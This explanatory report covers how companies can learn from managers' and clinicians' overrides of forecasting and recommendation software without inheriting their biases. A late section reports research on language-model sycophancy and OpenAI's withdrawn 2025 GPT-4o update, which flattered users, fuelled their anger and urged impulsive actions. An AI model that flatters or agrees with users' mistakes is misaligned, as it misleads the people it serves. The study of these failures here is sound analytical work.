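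Even after several cases, the estimate may be poor. If sales vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 30 units, the average effect of three events has a standard error of about 17 units. The software could start with the manager's figure and gradually replace it with the learned effect, using the same shrinkage formula as for individual managers' weights. Suppose she expects +50, past events averaged +24, and the company sets the formula so that the two figures count equally after three events. The software would use +50 for the first event, +37 after three events and about +29 after 12. A company would need to test this on its own data.

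A flag can also group events that have opposite effects. One of the retailer's reasons was that a new store had shifted demand. Planners raised the forecast in 77% of these cases and lowered it in 23%. An algorithm that pools these cases will make the same change to all of them, so the company needs separate codes for stores that gain customers and stores that lose them.

But more codes make the form longer, and planners may fill it in carelessly. The retailer let planners add secondary reasons, but advised the researchers to ignore them because they were often too vague. Mistaken flags distort the estimated effect. If a promotion really adds 40 units but a quarter of the "promotion" flags are wrong, the algorithm will learn an effect of about 30. It will then forecast real promotions 10 units too low and months with a mistaken flag 30 units too high. A company can catch some of these mistakes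 by checking the flags against its promotion calendar.

Planners may also flag events strategically, as the patent application acknowledges. A planner who can no longer enter +50 to get more stock can still choose whichever code raises the forecast most.

A company doesn't have to choose between reasons and sizes at the outset. AWS documentation for its planning software lists both the new value and the reason among the details of a forecast change. If a company stores both, it can fit

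predicted Y = α₀ + α₁F + α₂E + α₃A

and check on later months whether including A makes the forecasts more accurate. If it doesn't, the planners' sizes add nothing once the event is known, and the company can stop asking for them. It can run this check separately for each reason, since planners may judge the size of a store event well and the effect of a discount badly.

Planners may object to losing control over the size of adjustments even if the forecasts improve. In the interviews, a senior vice president described a forecast analyst who remains accountable for accuracy although the software makes the forecast without her input. The vice president called this "accountability without touchability", which creates frustration. A company that adopts flags should therefore judge planners on whether they reported the right events in time, and hold the people who run the algorithm responsible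 for the estimated effects.

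## What can be learned from overrides when outcomes are missing?

Managers' bias is much harder to correct when a company has no outcomes to compare their overrides with, even if it has recorded thousands of overrides. A shop that doesn't stock a part never learns whether the part would have sold. A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist doesn't see how the patient would have done without the referral.

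Suppose the software recommends stocking 100 units and the manager orders 120. She may know that demand will be 120. She may have good reason to expect only 100, but habitually overestimate by 20. Or she may correctly expect 100 and order 20 more because she dislikes empty shelves. The order looks the same each time, but the model should learn something different from it:

| Why she orders 120 | Right forecast | Right order |
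|---|---|---|
| She knows demand will be 120 | 120 | 120 |
| She overestimates by 20 | 100 | 100 |
| She dislikes empty shelves | 100 | 120 if the company shares her concern, otherwise 100 |

### Why more overrides don't settle it

The ambiguity can be written as

M = μ + b + s

where μ is the demand she has good reason to expect, b is her habitual overestimate and s is her safety margin. Even if b and s never change, 1,000 overrides provide 1,000 equations with 1,002 unknowns, because every month has its own μ. An analyst can pick any values for b and s and find monthly demands that fit. Sales figures would reveal the average μ, and therefore the sum b + s, but not how much of that sum is error and how much is caution.

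*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this limit. The paper models a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all her mistakes. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the actions she took. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible reward function.

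Watching the manager in more situations doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the analyst knows what she would do in all of them. An algorithm that acts on a guess about her aims could cause a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the manager's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Some useless explanations come very close to this minimum because they contain little besides such a description. One is that she wants nothing and simply places these orders. Another is that she wants to place exactly these orders, for their own sake, and does so perfectly.

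We also can't use simplicity to distinguish an explanation from its opposite. Suppose a manager wants profit and is fairly good at earning it. Her orders fit equally well with the explanation that she wants to lose money and is as bad at losing it as the first explanation says she is good at earning it. Written as a program, the second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it needs only two extra minus signs, one for the aim and one for the planner.

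A sensible explanation has to specify much more, such as how strongly she overreacts to a promotion and whether she does so for every product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are therefore longer than the useless ones, but they don't prove this part. Their proofs also make the mild assumption that the programming language can express simple operations briefly.

Despite this result, we may still be able to infer what people want. We constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. A company can safely assume, for example, that its managers don't hate profit. But to tell whether a manager's override came from habit rather than caution or knowledge, it needs assumptions that are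 easier to get wrong.

### Learning the errors along with the aims

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well an algorithm can do with weak assumptions. They simulated agents that moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents underestimated the risk of slipping onto a neighbouring square, and others overestimated it. Some looked only a few steps ahead or were tempted by small rewards nearby, and one planned perfectly. Each agent also had a version that made random errors, which brought the total to 12 kinds of agent.

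The researchers trained a neural network to model how an agent turned rewards into moves, then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards from the moves. They tried two ways to get around the limit, both assuming that an agent plans the same way in every task. In the first, the algorithm had the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the second, it had none of the rewards, so the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adapted it to the agent.

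The researchers scored the results by calculating how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it optimized for the inferred rewards.

| What the algorithm assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67% |
| The agent makes only random errors | 80% |
| The true rewards are known in most tasks | 90% |
| The agent is close to perfect, and its errors can be learned | 86% |
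| Nothing about the agent's competence | 3% |

The last row shows the theoretical limit in practice. When the algorithm didn't start by assuming that the agents were competent, it learned almost nothing about what they wanted. With one of the two assumptions, it did better than an algorithm that assumed the wrong kind of error.

But the neural network planned imprecisely, and this lost more reward than learning the biases gained. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the network with known rewards recovered only 87%. The exact calculation assumed perfect planning, yet it also recovered at least 96% for four of the five biased agents when they made no random errors. For two of the agents that did make random errors, it recovered only about 9%. In these simple tasks, mistaking random errors for deliberate choices reduced the recovered reward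 more than ignoring a bias did.

Shah and colleagues conclude that developers will need to combine data with what psychologists know about human bias. Their experiments involved no people, and they note that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. A manager may be too optimistic about new products and too pessimistic about old ones, so her errors on one kind of product may not help predict her errors on the other.

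### Agreement among experts

If several experts judge the same case, an analyst can use their agreement instead of an outcome. For example, three buyers might each say whether a shop should keep or drop each of 200 products, when nobody knows the right answers. The standard procedure is named after the statisticians Dawid and Skene.

1. Start with the votes. If two of the three buyers say "keep", give "keep" a probability of two-thirds.
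2. Treat these probabilities as correct. For each buyer, calculate how often she says "keep" for products that deserve to stay and how often for products that don't.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each product, so that more accurate buyers have more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule:

odds that "keep" is right = prior odds × product over all buyers of P(her vote if "keep" is right) / P(her vote if "drop" is right)

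Suppose half of the products deserve to stay. Anna says "keep" for 90% of those and for 10% of the rest. Ben and Carla each say "keep" for 60% of those that deserve to stay and for 40% of the rest. If Anna votes to keep a product and the other two vote to drop it, the odds that it deserves to stay are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4. That is a probability of 80%, so Anna's vote outweighs the other two combined.

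The procedure works without outcomes because it assumes the buyers make their errors independently. Three buyers can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two rates for each buyer and the share of products that deserve to stay. Two buyers would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

Even with three buyers, two solutions fit equally well, one in which the buyers are mostly right and another in which they are mostly wrong and every "keep" should be a "drop". This is the same problem as with the manager who wants to lose money. The analyst solves it by assuming that most buyers do better than chance.

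Independence is a riskier assumption. Suppose Ben and Carla learned from the same boss to drop any old product, and now always vote alike. Anna disagrees with them on one product in five. If we assume independence, the best-fitting explanation is that Ben and Carla are always right and Anna is right 80% of the time, even if she is the only one who looks at the products.

#### One expert per case

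Companies seldom pay several experts to judge the same case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate agreement among experts from records in which only one expert judged each case. They apply their method to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives about 15,000 calls a year. For each call, a worker decides whether a social worker should investigate.

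The county already used a model to support these decisions, and the researchers saw two problems with its training data. The first, known as selective labels, is that nobody sees what an investigation would have found if the call worker decides against one. The second is that the model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home, but a child can be at risk and need help without needing to leave. The researchers call this mismatch between the recorded outcome and the real aim a construct gap.

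Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions from the case data.
2. Find the cases in which it predicts a decision with high confidence, for example at least 95%.
3. Estimate how each of these predictions would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. Remove the cases in which the confidence depends on one or a few workers.
4. Train the final model on the workers' decisions in the remaining cases and on recorded outcomes everywhere else.

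Step 3 matters because workers don't receive calls at random. If one person takes most of the weekend calls, a model may predict decisions about those calls confidently just because that person decides consistently.

This approach is most useful where other corrections for selective labels fail. Those corrections depend on some experts having made the other choice in similar cases. In the bail study, for example, lenient judges released people whom stricter judges would have detained. If every call worker rejects a certain kind of call, no such cases exist, so De-Arteaga and colleagues use the workers' agreement in place of the missing outcomes.

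The method doesn't capture much private information, however. If a worker's decision depends on something the caller said that isn't in the data, the model can't predict that decision with 95% confidence, so the case drops out. The workers mostly teach the final model how they interpret data that it also has.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested the method on emergency-department records. They used real vital signs but simulated 20 experts. They also decided which patients needed priority, so they knew the right answers. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

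| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess for one group of patients, accurate for the rest | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Wrong about 72% of that group, accurate for the rest | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Half of the experts reject all women | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All experts reject 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
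| All experts reject all women | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In the first two rows, the combined method gained from the experts' decisions even though a model that copied those decisions performed at about chance level or worse. But the simulation made the experts very accurate about everyone outside the difficult group, including patients whose needs the recorded outcome missed. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find such knowledge where it exists, but it doesn't measure how often real experts have it.

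In the third and fourth rows, prejudice did little harm because the experts still disagreed or sometimes accepted women, so their decisions were less than 95% consistent. In the last row, they all made the same mistake, and the method reproduced it.

Records of decisions can't rule out such a shared error, but De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a warning sign. A developer can train the model with and without the experts' decisions and check how the gap between its selection rates for women and men changes. The gap moved against women by 10 to 21 percentage points when the method worked as intended and by 59 points when it failed. A shift doesn't prove bias, because the experts may have noticed a real difference that the recorded outcome hides. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether such a difference is plausible.

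In the hotline data, the researchers found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but that a model trained on removals from the home didn't. The combined method significantly improved precision for these cases, meaning that a larger share of the cases it selected were of the kind it was meant to find. Unlike the simulation, the hotline data doesn't include the right answers, so this result depends on the workers' consensus being correct.

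### An assumed model of the manager

An analyst who knows how a manager makes decisions can work out from an override what the manager must have believed. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner use this approach to infer hotel demand from managers' responses to price recommendations.

The interpretation of an override depends heavily on the assumed model of the manager's decision. Suppose a hotel's software predicts that the number of rooms booked will be 200 minus the price in euros. Revenue is then highest at €100, with 100 rooms booked. The manager charges €120 instead. If she wants to maximise revenue, she must think that demand is higher than predicted. A price of €120 maximises revenue when bookings equal 240 minus the price, so she expects to fill 120 rooms. But if she is short of cleaning staff and wants to fill only 80 rooms, €120 is the right price for the demand the software predicted.

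A model that assumes she maximises revenue will therefore raise its demand forecast by 40 rooms at every price, even though demand may not have changed. The night's bookings would show which explanation is right, since one predicts 120 rooms and the other 80. But even with them, the analyst would need assumptions about demand or the manager to estimate how many guests would have come at €100.

Shah and colleagues give an example of how assuming the wrong bias can mislead an algorithm. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late after several long nights. She probably underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes people overvalue immediate pleasure might instead conclude that she enjoys writing at night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

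A bias can also be informative if the analyst knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who stands near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Similarly, a cautious buyer might order the minimum of each of two untested products, while an optimist orders more of the one she believes in. Her order shows which product she prefers, but is weak evidence of how many units will sell.

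Checking whether the assumed model predicts new overrides is worthwhile, but accurate predictions can't confirm that the model is right about what the manager wants. If the hotel is always short of cleaners, both explanations predict that she will keep charging €120. The analyst learns more from a week in which their predictions differ, such as one with extra cleaning staff. If she then lowers her price to €100, she was probably limiting the number of guests.

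### When the override is itself the right answer

Sometimes the goal is to predict what the person will do, in which case the person's choice is the outcome and nothing is missing. For example, software that predicts which box a warehouse packer will use can learn from seeing her take a larger box than it recommended. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* cites a study of warehouse packers by Sun and colleagues (2022) as an example of using workers' deviations from an algorithm's advice to increase compliance.

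Following the packer can make sense even when the small box would have been better. Suppose the larger box costs 10 cents more, and a packer who rejects the recommended box wastes 15 cents' worth of time. Recommending the larger box costs an extra 10 cents every time. Recommending the small one costs nothing extra if she accepts it and 25 cents if she doesn't. The software should therefore recommend the larger box if the probability that she will switch is above

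10 / (10 + 15) = 0.4

This calculation is the same whether she switches because an item's recorded measurements are wrong or because she finds tight packing tedious. But a company that wants to use fewer large boxes needs to know the reason, because it could correct the measurements in the first case and might have to train or pay packers differently in the second. A rise in compliance doesn't show that the packing has improved, because the software could achieve perfect compliance by always recommending the box the packer would have taken anyway.

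Few of the overrides in earlier sections fit this description. A shop owner, for example, wants to know what customers will buy, and the manager's order is only evidence about that.

### Weighting clinicians by competence

Singh and colleagues give more weight to overrides from more capable clinicians. They want to prevent what they call suppression bias, in which a model drops sound but difficult recommendations because most clinicians who receive them lack the skill or confidence to act on them. Once the model stops giving the advice, clinicians can't correct the mistake by accepting it.

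They first sort overrides into five types, each of which calls for a different response:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the developer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something about the patient that isn't in the record | Add it to the model's inputs | The patient has stopped taking a medicine |
| Judgment | She has the same information but disagrees | Train the model on her choice | An experienced doctor withholds a drug because the patient's potassium is high |
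| Workflow | She agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Leave the override out of the training data | She will counsel the patient next week |
| Protocol | A rule of the clinic takes priority | Add the rule to the model's inputs | A cardiologist has to approve the drug |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence | Update her capability score and offer support | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers the patient instead |

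Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to estimate the probability of each type from what the clinician did instead, what she has overridden before, what skilled colleagues do when given the same advice, and any reason she entered. For example, a nurse who refers all heart patients regardless of their test results probably lacks confidence. If a doctor refers only one heart patient, he may have noticed something.

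The next step is to estimate how good each action is. If r is the recommended action and a′ is what the clinician did instead, the model assumes that

P(she prefers a′ to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

R is the value of an action for this patient, κ is the clinician's capability score from 0 to 1, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. This is the choice formula from Jeon, Milli and Dragan's framework, applied to two options, with a β that depends on the clinician. If a′ is better than r by one unit of value, a clinician with β = 0.5 chooses a′ 62% of the time and one with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time, so the second clinician's choice is stronger evidence about R.

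R also depends on how the clinic is paid. A clinic that charges per visit earns money from a referral, but one paid for results may lose money if the referral delays treatment. A referral could therefore reflect knowledge about the patient, lack of skill or a financial incentive, just as the manager's order for 120 units could have more than one explanation.

The developer knows neither R nor κ at the start, so the method alternates between them:

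1. Hold R fixed. Give each clinician a high κ if R predicts her decisions well and a low κ if it doesn't.
2. Hold κ fixed. Estimate R again, giving more weight to clinicians with a high κ.
3. Repeat.

#### Where the procedure can go wrong

Like the Dawid–Skene procedure, this method tends to give more weight to whoever agrees with its current answer, so its result depends on the starting point. In the earlier example, 35 of 50 clinicians decline to start a heart-failure drug because they doubt their own skill. We set β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1 and, for simplicity, add up the weights on each side.

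| Starting point | Weight against the drug | Weight for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials suggest κ = 0.2 for the 35 and κ = 0.9 for the 15 | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | 15 × 1.0 = 15 |
| Everyone starts with κ = 0.5 | 35 × 0.6 = 21 | 15 × 0.6 = 9 |

The model keeps recommending the drug if the initial scores are good, but wrongly favors referral if they are equal. In the second case, it predicts the 35 well and the 15 badly in the next round, so it raises the scores of the 35, who lack the skill, and lowers the scores of the 15, who have it. If the scores become 0.9 and 0.2, the weights are 35 to 4.5, and the model becomes more confident in its mistake.

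Singh and colleagues do plan to set the initial scores from credentials, experience and specialty. But they intend these scores to be vague and to change quickly, and would give all overrides equal weight for the first four to eight weeks. In this example, the assumption that credentials indicate competence, rather than the alternation, protects the drug.

The formula also fits their main example poorly. They imagine that 15% of experienced internists override the drug recommendation, compared with 55% of mid-career and 80% of early-career nurse practitioners. But if the drug is better than a referral, R(a′) − R(r) is negative, and the probability of an override stays below 50% for every positive β. The formula treats low skill as noise, so a clinician with little skill chooses almost at random and refers about half her patients. Referring 80% of them, as in the example, takes a systematic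 bias toward referral.

The software can reduce this problem by identifying capability overrides and giving them less weight when it estimates R. But it identifies them partly from R and κ, which it is also estimating. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish whether all three estimates converge.

The method also requires clinicians to differ in skill. If everyone overrode the drug recommendation equally often, the software couldn't distinguish a bad recommendation from a difficult one. When the rates differ, the method still depends on the assumption that the experienced internists are right. They might accept the drug more often because they are more skilled, because their employer pays for results, or because they trained under the guidelines on which the software bases its advice.

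The paper reports no validation, so it is unknown whether the weighting improves recommendations. Its override rates are illustrative, not measured. It was written by employees of Altitude, a vendor, who have a commercial interest in the claim that override data become more valuable the longer a company collects them. The five types are useful even without the rest of the method, because a clinic can ask for the type on its override form.

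### Evidence from outside the overrides

Each of these methods is easier to trust if the company has some evidence that doesn't come from the overrides themselves.

Delayed outcomes are the most direct evidence. Singh and colleagues plan to check their model against them. If the actions it rates highest are associated with worse results for patients, they would start again with stronger assumptions about who is competent. But doctors may refer sicker patients, so referred patients can do worse even when the referral was right. The clinic therefore has to compare patients who were equally ill to begin with. Records usually include hospital stays and deaths but often omit a slow decline, especially if the patient changes insurer or goes elsewhere for treatment.

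A company can learn how a manager errs without waiting for new outcomes by testing her on cases with known answers. It could give her old forecasts for products whose sales it knows and she doesn't, and pay her for accuracy so she has no reason to add a safety margin. If she enters 12 units too many on average across 30 products, and her errors have a standard deviation of 30, then her habitual overestimate is about 12 units, with a standard error of about 5.5. If she normally adds 20 units to live recommendations, the remaining 8 or so would be private information and caution.

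The test can't separate those two, because she can't phone a supplier about a product from three years ago. It also relies on her making the same errors in a test as at work. Shah and colleagues similarly assumed that their agents planned the same way in every task.

Test cases can also reveal what a manager is aiming for. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a very strong hand although her opponent, Bob, seems confident. She may want to win and think the odds favor her, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations. A hand in which she knows Bob's cards would help to distinguish them, because she would no longer be guessing who would win. Similarly, a manager might place an order when she already knows the demand, such as when a customer has a fixed contract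 for 100 units. If she still orders 120, it isn't because she overestimates demand.

Random assignment shows which differences come from the managers rather than from their cases. Suppose a company assigns products to two managers at random, and one adds 20 units on average while the other adds 5. Apart from chance, the 15-unit gap comes from the managers. It doesn't show which manager is closer to the truth, and both could be too high.

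A company can also randomise the recommendations. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* treats a recommendation as advice that a person may ignore, and assumes that it never makes a manager less likely to do what it recommends. Suppose managers hire 70% of applicants when the software recommends hiring and 30% of similar applicants when it recommends rejection. Then they would hire 30% and reject 30% whatever the software recommended, and they would follow its recommendation for the other 40%.

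For that 40%, an acceptance is no evidence that the advice was good, because the managers would have accepted the opposite advice too. Only the remaining 60% reflects their own judgment. These shares may change, because managers who notice that the software sometimes recommends at random may stop following it. The paper also allows that people may respond differently to the same recommendation from a different algorithm.

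Random selection is also the best way to choose which outcomes to collect if the company can afford only a few. A shop could pick 100 products at random and stock enough of each to meet any plausible demand. If the differences between the manager's figures and actual sales have a standard deviation of 30 units, the shop can estimate how much her figures exceed sales on average, with a standard error of 3 units. If she chose the 100 products herself, she would probably pick the ones she was sure about, and her figures for the rest could be much further off.

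## How do experts' errors end up in the model?

A company with few outcomes may hope that its managers' errors will cancel out once it has collected enough overrides. Noise does cancel out, but bias doesn't. Suppose a manager's figures run 10 units too high on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 20. If the noise in each override is independent of the rest, the average of n overrides has a mean squared error of

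10² + 20² / n = 100 + 400 / n

This is 500 for one override, 140 for ten and 104 for a hundred. It never falls below 100, however many overrides the company collects.

Adding managers lowers this floor only if their biases differ. If half of them run 10 units too high and half run 10 too low, the average has no bias. If they all learned the job from the same person and run 10 units too high, the floor stays at 100, and comparing their numbers won't reveal the bias. Li and Cai (2026) explain why in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. If the true answer were higher by some amount and every supervisor's error were lower by the same amount, all their labels would stay the same. For example, managers who enter 130, 135 and 140 disagree by the same amounts whether customers buy 135 units or 115.

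### A model of the expert

A model that copies an expert can be more accurate than the expert, because it drops the noise, which is the day-to-day variation in the expert's judgments of the same case. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied clinical psychologists who judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgments, and the formula was usually more accurate than the psychologist.

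Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan later found that formulas with random weights did about as well, as long as each test score counted in the right direction. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from consistency, and little from how much weight the experts gave each score.

The more of an expert's error is noise, the more a copy improves on her. In the example above, a perfect copy of the manager's average behaviour has a mean squared error of 100, against 500 for the manager herself. If her bias were 20 and her noise only 10, her error would still be 500, but the copy's would be 400. So a company whose model outperforms the managers it learned from can't conclude that the model is free of their bias.

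### Habits the model can predict

A model that treats overrides as the right answers reproduces whatever part of them it can predict from its inputs, including the managers' habits. Suppose a manager adds 20 units to every December forecast for no good reason. If the month is one of the inputs, the model learns to add 20 in December, which contributes 400 / 12, or about 33, to its average squared error over the year. If the month isn't an input, the model adds about 1.7 units to every month's forecast instead, which contributes about 3.

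Leaving out the month removes most of the habit, but it would also remove a real Christmas peak. Li and Cai prove a general version of this for linear models. They compare two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the model trained on their labels has an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest error.

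Removing a sensitive input may not help, because other inputs can stand in for it. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) gives the example of credit decisions, where a model trained without applicants' gender can still learn a past bias against women through salary, if men earn more. The review also describes policing models that rely on past arrests and so replicate racial bias in earlier police work, and Amazon's automated hiring tools, which systematically favoured men.

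### Acceptances that nobody checked

The expert doesn't have to make a wrong change for the model to learn an error. Suppose the software forecasts 120 units for each of 100 products that will sell 100. A planner checks 20 of the forecasts and corrects them to 100, then approves the other 80 without looking. If the developer treats every final figure as correct, the average target is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 120 = 116

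The model still has 16 of its 20 units of error, even though the planner was right about every product she looked at. Ten times as many records of this kind would still give 116.

The problem is worst before the outcomes of decisions are known. Singh and colleagues point out that, until then, a recommendation that a manager accepts out of habit counts as much as one accepted on informed judgement, so training favours whatever the software already recommends.

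They suggest looking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary. However, a careful clinician would also accept 95% of recommendations if 95% of them were good. A record of whether the reviewer opened the case would be more direct evidence, though a reviewer can open a case without thinking about it.

### Overrides from unusual cases

A developer who distrusts acceptances might train on overrides alone. This creates a different problem, because people tend to intervene in unusual cases.

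Suppose a hospital's software recommends 10 mg of a drug for 1,000 patients over 80. Doctors halve the dose for 100 frail patients and, after checking, accept 10 mg for the other 900. All these decisions are right, but the data include age and not frailty. A model trained only on the overrides will recommend 5 mg for everyone over 80, which is too little for 900 of them. A model trained on all 1,000 decisions will recommend about 9.5 mg, which is nearly right for most patients but almost twice what the frail ones need. The hospital has to record frailty to get both groups right.

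The magazine publisher discussed earlier had the opposite problem, because its model carried a lesson from regular issues over to exceptional ones.

Experts may also carry habits from one mix of cases to another. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this with models as teachers. In its example, a weak teacher learns to tell cows from camels in one set of pictures, then labels another set to train a stronger student. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so the teacher may rely partly on the background.

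If atypical pictures, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in both sets, the student becomes more accurate than its teacher once it has enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. Retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident helped consistently across ten teacher–student pairs. A manager who learned on product launches and now reviews established products may pass on her habits in a similar way, but the study didn't test people.

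### Extra weight for senior experts

Weighting experts by skill can protect a model from suppression bias. But if the highest-rated experts share a habit, the weighting strengthens that habit in the model. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and mention regional training and an organisation's culture as possible causes.

Suppose a company has 10 senior managers and 30 junior ones. The seniors are consistent, with noise of only 5 units, but they all run 15 units too high. The juniors have no bias but noise of 20. A single senior has a mean squared error of 15² + 5² = 250 and a single junior has 400, so the seniors deserve their higher ratings. The picture changes when the model averages everyone's figures:

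| Weighting | Bias of the average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors only | 0 | 13 |
| Everyone equal | 3.75 | 22 |
| Each senior counts three times | 7.5 | 60 |
| Seniors only | 15 | 228 |

Rating managers against actual sales doesn't prevent this, because each manager's score reflects both bias and noise, and averaging removes only the noise. The company should estimate each manager's bias and subtract it before weighting. Without their 15 units of bias, the seniors would be far more accurate than the juniors.

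Singh and colleagues point out that a model with this problem can look internally consistent, so they recommend comparing it with clinical guidelines, other sites and patient outcomes. They infer the risk from how the weighting works and don't report a measured case.

Li and Cai support the concern by proving that weights based on the supervisors' own errors can leave a linear model with an avoidable error many times larger than the best weights would. They also find that a small number of correct labels may be enough to choose better weights. The number needed depends on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved (at most two for three supervisors), not on how many inputs the model has.

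### Chatbots that agree with the user

Chatbot developers train their models on human approval, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with a mistake to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings learns to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. More ratings of this kind don't help, because the errors favor agreement and so don't average out.

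In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score each answer during training, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

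OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. The main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the scores are

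honest: 1 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.8 + 0.1w

The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.4. At 0.5 the flattering answer scores higher, so training makes flattery more common, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and its trial with a small group of users relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings it had used for training. Those users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measurements looked good. The testers had noticed something the measurements missed, as a merchant might after hearing news from a supplier.

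This is a company's account of its own product, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removed only the user feedback, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy the feedback caused. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That will help only if users come to regret the flattery.

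### Strong models with weak supervisors

It might seem that a capable enough model would recognise its supervisors' errors and ignore them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this idea at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the fallible human:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then use it to label new examples. Its labels contain errors.
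2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They measured the student's success by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers gets 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly also makes the supervisor's errors, so it gets 60% and recovers none of the gap.

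| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

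Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but they did worst on the task closest to learning from human feedback. They also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the examples, as it began to learn the errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly.

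Larger student models copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which supports the idea that capable models can do better than their supervisors. But Burns and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when the supervisors are people. The large models may have learned little about how small models err, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes.

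The researchers also rewarded the student for making confident predictions, even when those contradicted the labels. On the language questions, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some other settings, it helped little or made results worse.

This remedy is riskier with managers' overrides. The small model answered the same questions as the large model, but less accurately. A manager, however, may know that a competitor has closed, which the model can't infer from its data. If the developer trains the model to keep its own forecast when the two disagree, it will discard her knowledge along with her errors.

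### Random and systematic errors

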